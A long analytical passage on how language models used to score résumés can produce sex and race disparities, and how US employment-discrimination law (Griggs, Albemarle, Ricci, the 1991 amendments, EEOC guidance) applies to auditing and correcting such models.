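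Castleman and colleagues tested competence more finely, using pairs in which one applicant had every qualification the other had and at least one more. When the difference was a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant about 90% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 55%. In most of the errors, the model failed to choose between the applicants rather than picking the weaker one. Larger and newer models generally did better, so this problem is probably less serious with today's best models, but a cheap model may still have it.

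### Equal scores and unequal selection rates

If a competent model gives the same average score to résumés that differ only in having a male or female name, that is good evidence that the names have little average effect on scores for the jobs and instructions tested.

Equal average scores for male and female names do not guarantee equal selection rates, even for the tested résumés. If two résumés score 60 and 90 under male names but 70 and 80 under female names, both averages are 75. With a cutoff of 85, one résumé passes under a male name and none passes under a female name.

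The larger limitation of name-swap tests is that real groups of applicants do not have identical résumés. In the earlier example, men were twice as likely as women to have managed a team. A language model that ignored names and approved only applicants with this experience would show no gap in a name-swap test but would still select women at half the rate of men. The employer would then have to justify relying on management experience, and the name-swap result would not be evidence for that.

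A model can also satisfy the four-fifths rule while treating applicants differently because of apparent race. If it approved 30% of applicants with white names and 28% of otherwise identical applicants with Black names, the impact ratio in an equally qualified pool would be 0.93, well above four-fifths. Because only the names differed, the gap would still be evidence of different treatment.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure both kinds of influence. They generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics, so that education and experience vary with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the effect of sex or race on a model's scores:

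$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through qualifications} + \text{effect through proxies}$$

The qualifications were education and years of experience, and the proxies were name and home state. Suppose a model adds three points for women directly, but women lose three points because they have less experience on average. The total gap is zero, but a name-swap test might still show a clear preference for women. The researchers tested 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and trait, and in six of them a direct effect and an indirect one cancelled out in this way.

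The split depends on which features count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues treat education as job-related, but Duke Power lost its case because it could not show that its diploma requirement was job-related.

Selection rates for real applicants are the more relevant evidence of disparate impact. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with a proprietary hiring model. The best language model had an impact ratio of 0.81 by race, and every language model fell below 0.80 for some combination of race and sex. The proprietary model stayed above 0.90. The researchers blame bias in the language models, but the ratios alone cannot rule out differences in qualifications. The proprietary model's better figures suggest that much of the disparity was avoidable. However, Castleman and colleagues point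 out that the study measured accuracy by agreement with past hiring decisions, which may have been prejudiced.

An impact ratio from a name-swap test cannot replace one from real applicants. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one of 34 comparisons had a ratio below four-fifths, because a model selected 50% of applications under white men's names and 65% under Black women's. The test used only 24 synthetic profiles, and the researchers warn that it does not measure the impact of a system in actual use.

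Even real selection rates can hide disparate impact if a software company combines the results for all its customers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues for measuring impact for each position separately. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. The combined impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for each job is 0.5.

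## When a model that copies past decisions counts as job-related

An employer whose model selects women at half the rate of men can win a disparate-impact case by showing that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that this defence would protect many models trained on prejudiced decisions.

Their argument has three premises. Employers build models to predict something they value, such as sales or length of service. Courts and the Uniform Guidelines accept a practice as job-related if it predicts such an outcome. And plaintiffs usually have no practical way to show that a correlation in the data is spurious. If all three are true, Title VII "would appear to bless" many models whose correlations come from past prejudice.

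In their EEOC testimony, Barocas and Selbst add that the predicted outcome has to matter for the job. An employer could hardly justify rejecting people over a suspected criminal record that was irrelevant to the work, even if an algorithm made the decision. But if the outcome matters, the employer's burden is fairly light. Some courts ask for a "manifest relationship" with the job and others for a significant correlation with performance, and neither standard requires perfect predictions.

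For a model trained on hiring decisions, the weakest premise is the one about what employers predict. The employer wants good workers, but the model predicts whom the employer's recruiters would have chosen. Whether the recruiters' choices are an acceptable substitute depends on the rules for validation, the process of gathering evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job.

### Validation and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*

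The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of validity. To show criterion validity, an employer needs evidence that people's scores are statistically related to some measure of their job performance (the criterion). Content validity means that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validity concerns a trait such as honesty. The employer needs evidence that the procedure measures honesty and that honesty matters for important parts of the job.

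A model that scores résumés does not sample anyone's work, so the employer probably can't rely on content validity. Construct validity would also be hard to show for a model that copies recruiters, because the only trait it clearly measures is how closely applicants resemble the people those recruiters liked. The employer would most likely rely on criterion validity.

The Supreme Court examined a study of that kind in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill in North Carolina had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer to those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few passed. Several white workers already in senior jobs could not pass the tests either.

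Four months before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. Two supervisors ranked each of 105 workers against colleagues in similar positions, and the psychologist compared the rankings with the workers' test scores. He found a significant correlation for the required pair of tests in only two of the ten job groups he studied.

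The Court found four defects:

- The results were too patchy to justify using the tests for all the skilled jobs, and nobody had analysed which skills each job needed.
- The company had told supervisors only to decide who "did a better job", a standard the Court called "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations".
- Most of the workers in the study were near the top of the promotion ladder, while the tests screened people for jobs lower down.
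- The workers were experienced and almost all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

The Court did not rule out supervisors' rankings altogether. It quoted the EEOC guidelines then in force, which allowed such rankings but told employers to examine them closely for bias. The guidelines also warned that minority workers might get unfairly low ratings even from unprejudiced supervisors, for instance because they were new and had had less chance to learn the job.

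### Can a hiring decision be the criterion?

A recruiter's decision is weaker evidence of job performance than the rankings in *Albemarle*, because the supervisors had at least seen people work. The Court's objection to the rankings also applies to recruiters' decisions, since nobody can tell from the word "rejected" in a file which qualities the recruiter was looking for, or whether any two recruiters were looking for the same ones. The guidelines that the Court quoted required a criterion to represent "major or critical work behaviors", and being hired is not a work behaviour. So agreement with past recruiters should not count as criterion validity by itself. At St George's, for example, the close match showed only that the program made similar decisions to the selection panel.

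An employer might try to argue in two steps, by showing that the model agrees closely with its recruiters and that the recruiters' choices predict performance. This is less convincing than it sounds. If $r_{mh}$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the hiring decisions, and $r_{hp}$ is the correlation between the decisions and performance, then the correlation between the model's scores and performance can be as low as

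$$r_{mh}\,r_{hp} - \sqrt{(1-r_{mh}^2)(1-r_{hp}^2)}$$

If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with past hiring decisions, and those decisions have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, the correlation between the scores and performance could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. The employer would need performance data to find out where in that range it falls.

A better study would compare the model's scores with the later performance of people the employer hired. A model trained on hiring decisions could do well in this comparison, and the employer would then have proper evidence of criterion validity. However, the study would leave out everyone the recruiters had wrongly rejected. A plaintiff could liken it to the *Albemarle* study, whose subjects differed from the people who would have to take the tests.

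Even complete information about who was qualified might not defeat the defence. In history A, where the recruiters rejected half of the qualified women, a model that copied them would correctly select 450 people, correctly reject 1,400 and wrongly reject 150. The psychologist in *Albemarle* used a measure of correlation called the phi coefficient, which for this model would be

$$\phi = \frac{450 \times 1{,}400 - 0 \times 150}{\sqrt{450 \times 1{,}550 \times 600 \times 1{,}400}} \approx 0.82$$

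With 2,000 applicants, a correlation of only 0.05 would be statistically significant, so a model that copies past decisions would easily pass the job-relatedness test. This supports Barocas and Selbst's premise that predictive models tend to satisfy it.

The coefficient is 1.0 for men and 0.64 for women when calculated separately. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should investigate, where feasible, whether a group with lower scores also performs worse on the job. In history A, that investigation would reveal the problem only if the employer knew how the rejected women would have performed.

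Large datasets make statistical significance an even weaker test. With 105 people, a correlation has to be about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000, it only has to be about 0.006, and would explain less than a hundredth of 1% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes that courts ask whether a correlation is reasonable evidence instead of whether it is statistically significant. It also proposes judging validity by whether a procedure rests on the essential and important requirements of the job. An employer would then have to explain what the recruiters' decisions had to do with those requirements.

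### Kim's classification bias

Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argues that the usual defence becomes a tautology if "job related" means "statistically correlated", since data mining only finds correlations. In one study, employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the preinstalled one. The correlation might reflect an unobserved trait or be a coincidence. Kim thinks an employer should need more than such a correlation to justify using a model that disadvantages a protected group.

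Kim proposes treating "classification bias" as a form of discrimination. The term covers any scheme for sorting or scoring workers, including an algorithm, that worsens inequality or disadvantage along lines of race, sex or another protected trait. A plaintiff could establish a case by showing that the model had an adverse effect when run on its own training data. The employer would then have to prove that errors in the data or in the model's construction were not biasing the results, and that the relationships the model relied on were meaningful. A correlation would not be enough to justify using a model if nobody could tell what was driving its decisions.

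The reason for putting this burden on employers is that a plaintiff who had to find the source of the bias might need to audit hundreds of thousands of pieces of information from several unrelated sources, and the developers would probably claim the data and the model as trade secrets.

Kim finds a legal basis in section 2000e-2(a)(2), which forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of a protected trait. This provision doesn't mention job-relatedness or business necessity, terms Congress put in subsection (k) in 1991 without changing (a)(2). Subsection (a)(2) might therefore forbid more than the usual disparate-impact doctrine covers.

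This reading stretches the statute. Kim acknowledges that the Supreme Court has come to treat (a)(2) as the textual basis for *Griggs*, which suggests that (a)(2) already is the disparate-impact provision. Subsection (k) allows a plaintiff to establish disparate impact "only if" its conditions are met, which include the employer's defence. A claim that a neutral-looking model disadvantages women closely resembles a disparate-impact claim, so a court might well see classification bias as a way to avoid the defence that Congress wrote.

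Kim's proposal also conflicts with precedent because it would excuse a biased model if the employer's selection process as a whole had no disparate effect. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written exam screened out Black candidates at a higher rate, but the employer promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court still allowed the claim, because Title VII protects each person's chance to compete and not only the group's overall result. Kim accepts that the law would have to depart significantly from existing doctrine, and suggests that courts could adjust disparate-impact doctrine instead of recognising a separate claim.

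In history B the recruiters made no mistakes, but the records are identical to those in history A, so an honest employer could not use its files to prove that its labels were unbiased. It would lose under Kim's rule unless it had other evidence. Barocas and Selbst warned that a very strict version of business necessity would "all but halt" the use of data mining. One could defend Kim's result by arguing that the employer chose to train on those decisions and can collect outside evidence more easily than applicants can.

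Courts could adopt a more modest rule and examine training labels as carefully as they examined the supervisors' rankings in *Albemarle*. They would ask who made the decisions, what instructions those people had and whether anyone had checked for bias. This rule would not need a new reading of (a)(2).

### Accuracy measured on biased labels

Both sides would probably cite accuracy figures, which biased labels can distort. In history A, as in the earlier held-out test, a model that perfectly copied the recruiters' decisions would score 100% on the records, while a perfectly fair model would score only 92.5%.

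Real models also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose each model is right a share $a$ of the time by its own standard, meaning the recruiters' decisions for the copying model and the true labels for the fair one. If a share $d$ of the recorded labels are wrong, and the ordinary mistakes have nothing to do with which labels those are, each model's accuracy by the other standard is

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)d$$

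With $a$ at 90% and $d$ at 7.5%, this is 84%. The copying model would then score 90% on the records and 84% on the truth, and the fair model would score the reverse. The employer could accurately report that, on its own records, the fair model was six points less accurate than the copying model.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that this problem has misled researchers into seeing a conflict between fairness and accuracy. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they simulated it. They generated some datasets from scratch and built others from the COMPAS records on reoffending, treating the recorded labels as true and producing a biased version. They sampled these records so that the true rates were equal for the two groups, as the "we're all equal" assumption requires.

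They compared ordinary models with three kinds of fairer model, one of which used Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate when tested on biased labels, as earlier studies had found. But they were more accurate than the ordinary models when tested on the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

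This result depends largely on the true rates being equal. Wick and colleagues also tested COMPAS data in which the true rates differed. There, enforcing equal selection rates made the models less accurate on the true labels when the label bias was small, and improved accuracy only once the bias was large enough. An employer in history B could therefore reasonably say that a fairness rule would make its model less accurate.

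Their own method adds a penalty based on people whose outcomes are unknown, such as new applicants:

$$\text{total error} = \text{error on labelled records} + \eta\,(\bar{p}_w - \bar{p}_m)^2$$

Here $\bar{p}_w$ and $\bar{p}_m$ are the average scores of women and men among the unlabelled people, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. In another experiment, the researchers made favourable outcomes rarer for one group in the training sample. The two methods that enforced fairness on the sample overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group. The new method kept selection rates almost equal because the unlabelled data did not have the same skew.

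According to NeurIPS's decision on *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers found the technical contribution and the experiments lacking, but thought the ideas more interesting than those in most papers. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the paper's results and reaches a different conclusion about reweighing, finding that it corrects for selection bias but not for label bias. This casts doubt on how Wick and colleagues compared the methods, more than on their point that biased labels make poor test data.

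*ABCFair* (2024) supports that point without simulated data of this kind. It trained models with fairness methods on the biased labels in a school-performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. Fairness appeared to reduce accuracy when the models were tested on the biased labels, but the two improved together on the unbiased labels. The methods that offered the best compromise between fairness and accuracy by the usual test did worse on the unbiased labels, so a developer who relied on that test could easily have chosen badly.

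### A cleaned model as the alternative practice

These distortions also matter when a plaintiff offers an alternative practice, the last step of a disparate-impact case. Barocas and Selbst say the obvious alternative to a faulty model is a corrected one. But if the employer tests both models on its own records, the corrected one may look less effective, as with the scores of 90% and 84%. Kim notes that the 1991 statute did not make clear exactly what a plaintiff must prove about an alternative, so even a small apparent loss of accuracy could decide the case.

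Barocas and Selbst identify two other obstacles. A court may see that a model's results are unequal when nobody knows why, and an employer can hardly refuse an alternative that nobody has identified. Many employers also buy their software from another company and cannot change how it works.

Black and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, would require employers to look for less discriminatory alternatives themselves. Their proposal rests on model multiplicity, the finding that there are almost always several models that perform equally well but have different disparate impacts. They argue that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if an equally accurate one would exclude fewer women. They would therefore require an employer defending its model to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also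 want regulators to require such searches.

This would move some of the plaintiff's work to the employer. The statute requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative, so an employer could object that the proposal changes the burden of proof. Black and colleagues answer that searching for alternatives is part of the employer's own defence, because a disparity the employer could easily have avoided was not necessary.

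### Limits on the search

Dropping the diploma requirement in *Griggs* was an easy alternative to understand, but it is harder to decide what counts as a genuine alternative to a statistical model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that measured accuracy and selection rates are not enough to identify one. If no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff could propose a rule that selects exactly the people with favourable labels in the employer's old data, and everyone who has applied since. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity among the new applicants, but no employer could use it.

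A developer would normally detect such a rule by testing it on data that wasn't used to build it. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have had access to all the data, leaving none for a test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. They suggest comparing how complicated the two models are. If an employer used a simple logistic regression because it had few records, a court should be wary of a huge neural network that fits those records better.

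It may be unfair to judge an employer's choice of model using data collected after the choice was made. Suppose two models looked identical during development, the employer picked one arbitrarily, and a year of real applications then showed that the other would have selected more women. Laufer and colleagues think data from before the model's use is the better basis for deciding whether the employer did anything wrong, but that all the data should help decide which model to use in future.

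They also examine the argument that accuracy and equal selection rates inevitably conflict. They measure a model's usefulness by the share of qualified people it selects, minus $\lambda$ times the share of unqualified people it selects. Some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the employer's model whenever the model's usefulness is no higher than

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_m}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\,n_w}{n_-}\right](b_m - b_w)$$

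Here $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of men and women, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and $b_m$ and $b_w$ are the shares of men and women who are qualified.

If the employer treats its 450 hires as the qualified people and sets $\lambda$ to 1, the threshold is 0.90. A model that selected 70% of the people hired and 9% of those rejected would score only 0.61, so the employer could not claim that its disparity was mathematically unavoidable. A model that copied the recruiters' decisions perfectly would score 1, and no rule with equal selection rates could match it. But under the true labels of history A, men and women are equally likely to be qualified, so the last term of the formula is zero and the threshold rises to 1. A rule with equal selection rates could then achieve a perfect score.

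The theorem shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that anyone could build it from the features on an application form.

An employer might also object that the search would take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better model exists is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. However, they show that, given full information about the applicants, a computer can efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one. If a court required only a significant improvement, the search would not have to find the best possible model.

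In their experiment on census data, they trained up to 100 models on random resamples of the same records and chose the one with the smallest disparity on a separate set. Across 2,000 repetitions, searching through more models reduced the average disparity on new data without making the models less useful. But the more models they trained, the less likely they were to pick the one that turned out to have the smallest disparity.

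Laufer and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes over the dataset and the outcome it records. A search that follows their definition but measures accuracy on prejudiced decisions could rule out the fair model in history A, because that model would score 84% and the copying model 90%. The plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that the labels were unreliable.

That may require less new evidence than it seems. If we ignore ordinary mistakes, the fair model in history A and the copying model differ on only 150 women, so the court would not need true labels for the other 1,850 applicants. Independent assessors could reread those 150 applications. If more than 75 of the women were qualified, the fair model would be more accurate, whatever the old records showed.

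## When correcting the data is itself discrimination

An employer that no longer trusts its past hiring decisions may want a model that does not copy them. Building one often requires using past applicants' sex. Relabelling and reweighing, for example, both start by comparing how often the employer hired men and women. But Title VII forbids an employer to reject a man because of his sex, and a man rejected using a model trained on the corrected data could argue that his sex was the reason.

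Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a paradox in which an employer must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but must consider them to avoid disparate impact, because other features act as proxies for those traits.

No court appears to have decided whether cleaning training data is unlawful discrimination. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, expected courts to face such questions soon and thought the answers unclear. Most of the argument is about how far to extend a Supreme Court decision on firefighters' exams.

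### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes how the exams were developed. The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop them. The firm interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and sent questionnaires to most of them. It oversampled minority firefighters at this stage so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Each three-member panel for the oral exam had two minority members.

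The city's rules required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. It had eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
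| Eligible for immediate promotion to captain | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, far below four-fifths. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out. White firefighters and at least one Hispanic firefighter, who would probably have been promoted, then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbour to record the study materials on tape and had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

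The trial court sided with the city, reasoning that everyone had taken the same test and nobody had been promoted. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that even if the city wanted only to avoid liability, it had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification.

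The firefighters argued that avoiding a disparate impact could never justify intentional discrimination, or could justify it only if the employer was actually breaking the disparate-impact law. The Court rejected the first position because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination. It rejected the second because employers can rarely be certain that they are breaking the law, so requiring an actual violation would nearly end voluntary compliance. The city wanted a good-faith belief to be enough. The Court thought this would encourage employers to discard sound tests at the slightest disparity and would amount to a quota system in practice.

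It adopted a standard from constitutional cases about government programmes to remedy past discrimination. An employer may discriminate on purpose to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

A large disparity establishes only the first step of a disparate-impact case. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. It had strong evidence of neither. The consulting firm had offered to document the exams' validity, but the city never asked for its report. The city suggested alternatives, such as cutting the written exam's weight from 60% to 30% of the score, but had no evidence that this would identify good officers equally well.

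The Court's ruling had two limits that matter for training data. It did not decide whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which applies to public employers such as New Haven. It also did not question an employer's freedom to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The majority stressed that the firefighters had prepared for months under rules the city had announced.

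Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but would probably have allowed less at the design stage. He wrote that an employer that avoided a racial quota but designed its hiring practices to reach the same result would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain". He also doubted that the disparate-impact law was constitutional.

*Ricci* concerned race, but a federal appeals court applied its logic to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011), according to the Office of Legal Counsel.

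### The ban on adjusting test scores

A second rule applies even when an employer has a good reason to treat groups differently. Under section 2000e-2(l), as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), an employer may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress added this rule in 1991 to stop race-norming. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* describes the practice in a system that used an aptitude test to refer people to employers. Raw scores were converted into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and "other". An applicant who did better than 70% of the Black test-takers and one who did better than 70% of the "other" group would both get a score of 70, even if their raw scores were far apart. The aim was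 to keep the test from reducing minority applicants' job opportunities.

In Bent's example, a city's written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while the reverse is true of its field test. The city may not give the written exam more weight for white candidates and the field test more weight for everyone else. A federal appeals court has said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would also break the rule. Courts have allowed one kind of exception, for physical fitness tests, in a case where an employer required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women.

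It is less clear whether a model that scores résumés is an "employment related test". The employer uses the score much as it would use an exam score, though the applicant doesn't take an exam. If the rule covers such models, using a lower cutoff for women would clearly violate it.

Applying one formula to everybody may not satisfy the rule either. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that changing the weights of the written and oral exams "could well have violated" it, although the new weights would have applied to every candidate. The Court said more definitely that the city would have broken the law if, after seeing the results, it had rounded scores to whole numbers and treated equal scores as ties to make minority scores look higher. An employer that retrains its model because it dislikes the list of applicants the model produced would be in a similar position.

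### Which methods use the protected trait, and when?

The methods for cleaning a model differ in when they use race or sex. In the table, the employer is trying to reduce a disparity between men and women.

| When the developer uses applicants' sex | Methods | Main legal objection |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Redaction; rubric features chosen for their relevance to the job | Weak, unless the employer adopted the method to change the proportion of women |
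| Only to test for disparity | Comparing several models and choosing the one with the smallest gap | The employer chose the model because of its effect on each sex |
| In training | Relabelling; reweighing; requiring equal opportunity | The employer treated past applicants' records differently because of sex, and *Ricci* may require strong evidence to justify this |
| When scoring an applicant | Feldman repair; group-specific cutoffs | Two people with the same application get different treatment because of sex, and section 2000e-2(l) may forbid it outright |

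The row a method belongs in can depend on how a developer carries it out. Parasurama and Sedoc used gender data to find the terms that revealed gender, so their redaction took sex into account before any model scored an applicant. A rubric would belong in the second row if the employer tried several rubrics and kept the one that selected the most women.

Feldman and colleagues' repair also changes the training features, but it belongs in the last row because the developer needs to know each new applicant's sex to apply it. It closely resembles race-norming, since both treat people with the same rank in their own groups as equal. Years of experience are not a test score in the ordinary sense, so section 2000e-2(l) might not apply. But giving men and women different credit for the same experience is still disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. Ranking people within some other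 category, such as their high school, would avoid using sex directly, though the purpose of doing so could still be an issue.

Reweighing is different because the finished model does not use the applicant's sex. In the earlier proxy example, the uncleaned model scored a set of 900 women and 100 men below everyone else. If the employer filled 450 jobs from the top and broke ties at random, it would hire nobody from this set and 45% of the other 1,000 applicants, or about 405 men and 45 women. After reweighing, everyone would have the same score and a 22.5% chance of being hired. Each of the 100 men in the low-scoring set would gain as much as each woman in it, and each of the 100 women outside it would lose as much as each man there.

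Men as a group would still get fewer jobs, about 225 instead of 405. A man who lost his advantage could say that the employer had changed the model because too many people like him were getting hired. Legal writers disagree mainly about whether that amounts to disparate treatment.

### Is altering training data discrimination?

Cofone thinks the law should encourage employers to alter their records before training a model on them, to prevent a disparate impact. The altered records would deliberately misrepresent the actual applicants to resemble the applicants we believe there would have been without structural inequality.

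That goal is broader than correcting an employer's own wrong decisions. Cofone's approach could justify changing the records even in history B, where the recruiters made no mistakes, if discrimination by earlier employers had left fewer women qualified. The employer would then find it harder to defend the change as a response to its own discrimination.

In a later article, *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim argues that many corrections need no special defence because they are not discrimination. Employers may lawfully collect data on race and try to attract a more diverse applicant pool. By the same reasoning, fixing a flaw in the data or choosing a better outcome to predict removes an unfair obstacle without favouring anyone because of race. Some methods would probably still be unlawful, and the legality of others is unclear.

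Kim argues in part that there is no single correct model to compare a corrected one against. Developers make many choices, and equally accurate models can select different people, so a rejected applicant can't necessarily claim that he would otherwise have gotten the job. This argument works well when an employer is choosing between two sensible outcomes to predict. It is weaker for reweighing, because the employer can train the same model with and without the weights and list the applicants whose results change. A better reply to those applicants is that nobody is entitled to an advantage that a model learned from prejudiced decisions. However, that reply requires evidence of prejudice, and a gap in hiring rates alone is not enough.

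Bent concludes that even if a court treats the corrections as discrimination, voluntary "algorithmic affirmative action" should be legal under both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting test scores. He also concludes that at least some forms should be constitutional when governments use them.

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more worried about the legal risk and argue that developers should tailor a correction to the cause of the bias. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, explains the risk by comparing the use of race inside a model to a point system. Courts may treat the two alike, even though a computer chose the number of points in the model.

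The opposing view is that an employer's purpose can make even a neutral change unlawful. In its June 2026 opinion on disparate impact, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On this view, the victims are the people whose share shrinks, and an employer could not defend itself by showing that its finished model ignored race or that it had used data on race only to compare several models.

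The legal authority for this position is weaker than its wording suggests. The opinion cites a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, and a voting-rights decision about race in decisions by government actors. It extends the voting-rights decision to decisions made "at the behest of" the government, a phrase the Court did not use.

The position also fits awkwardly with the statute. An employer can lose for refusing an alternative practice that a plaintiff proposes, so it would be odd if an employer could also lose for finding and adopting one itself. In *Ricci*, the Court said it had to give effect to the prohibitions on both disparate treatment and disparate impact where possible. Scalia accepted that the statute sometimes requires employers to act because of race, but he saw this as a reason to question whether the statute is constitutional.

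### Voluntary affirmative action

An employer might also defend a correction as voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a company's craft-training programme for Black workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a county agency count sex as one factor when promoting a woman. Neither employer had to admit past discrimination.

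Reweighing old records reserves no jobs for women, so it is milder than the plan in *Weber*. But an open plan with a stated aim and an end date is easier to assess than weights inside a model. An employer relying on these cases would do well to record why it used the weights and when it would stop.

More recent decisions make this defence less secure. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that Title VII protects every individual equally, and rejected an extra burden that several appeals courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups. A man who challenges a reweighted model therefore doesn't have to prove more than a woman would. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that *Weber* and *Johnson* may conflict with the reasoning in *Ames*, but the Court did not overrule them.

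On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual. The guidelines had allowed an employer to take affirmative action after a "reasonable self analysis" if it had a "reasonable basis", such as practices that tended to have an adverse effect. It did not need to establish that it had violated Title VII. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a lawful plan had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, and could not unnecessarily harm people outside the favoured group. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions.

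Title VII gives a defence to employers that rely in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the 1979 guidelines no longer support this defence for actions taken after the rescission, but earlier actions keep whatever protection they had. The loss may be small, since the EEOC said it could find no case in which the guidelines had protected an employer.

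The rescission does not change Title VII, and an agency cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The EEOC declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law. Employers can still cite both cases, but the EEOC, which enforces Title VII against private employers, is now less likely to accept arguments based on them.

### A former manager who rejected women

Suppose the two recruiters in the earlier example, who read randomly assigned applications, were both managers. Each hired 150 of 500 men, but one hired 100 of 500 women and the other, who has since left, hired 50. The employer then finds emails in which the former manager says he rejected women because they were women. It has not yet trained a model or scored any new applicants.

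| What the employer does | Men and women hired in the training data | Impact ratio | Treats records differently by sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the records as they are | 30% and 15% | 0.50 | No |
| Drops all of the former manager's records | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | No |
| Reweights the women he assessed to match his colleague's hiring rate | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes |
| Reweighs all the records to equalise hiring rates | 22.5% and 22.5% | 1.00 | Yes |

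In the third option, each of the 50 women the former manager hired counts as two, and each of the 450 he rejected counts as about 0.89. The training data then contain the equivalent of 200 hired women, the number the colleague's decisions suggest for the whole pool.

Cofone would probably see the emails as a good reason to alter the records, but not as a limit on how much to alter them. If wider inequality also held women back, he might support equal rates. *Race-Aware Algorithms* offers a stronger argument for the third option, because the employer knows that some labels are false and who produced them, and is fixing that fault. *Big Data Affirmative Action* defends a similar approach, in which an algorithm corrects only the discriminatory harm that data scientists have measured. But the third option corrects too little if the colleague also turned away some qualified women.

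The emails are much better evidence than New Haven had, but they do not automatically satisfy *Ricci*. They prove that the former manager intentionally discriminated, while the test in *Ricci* is whether the employer would be liable for disparate impact if it used the uncorrected model. The impact ratio of 0.50 would satisfy the first step of a plaintiff's case, and the emails would make it hard to argue that the manager's decisions were a sound measure of merit. The employer would still benefit from checking whether the uncorrected model predicts job performance and whether the reweighted one predicts it equally well. If a court accepts Kim's argument, the employer won't need this evidence, but no court has adopted the argument yet, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

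Section 2000e-2(l) should be less of a problem because nobody has a score yet, and the finished model will give a man and a woman with the same application the same result. If the employer had already scored the new applicants, its position would be much closer to New Haven's, and the remarks in *Ricci* about changing weights would count against it.

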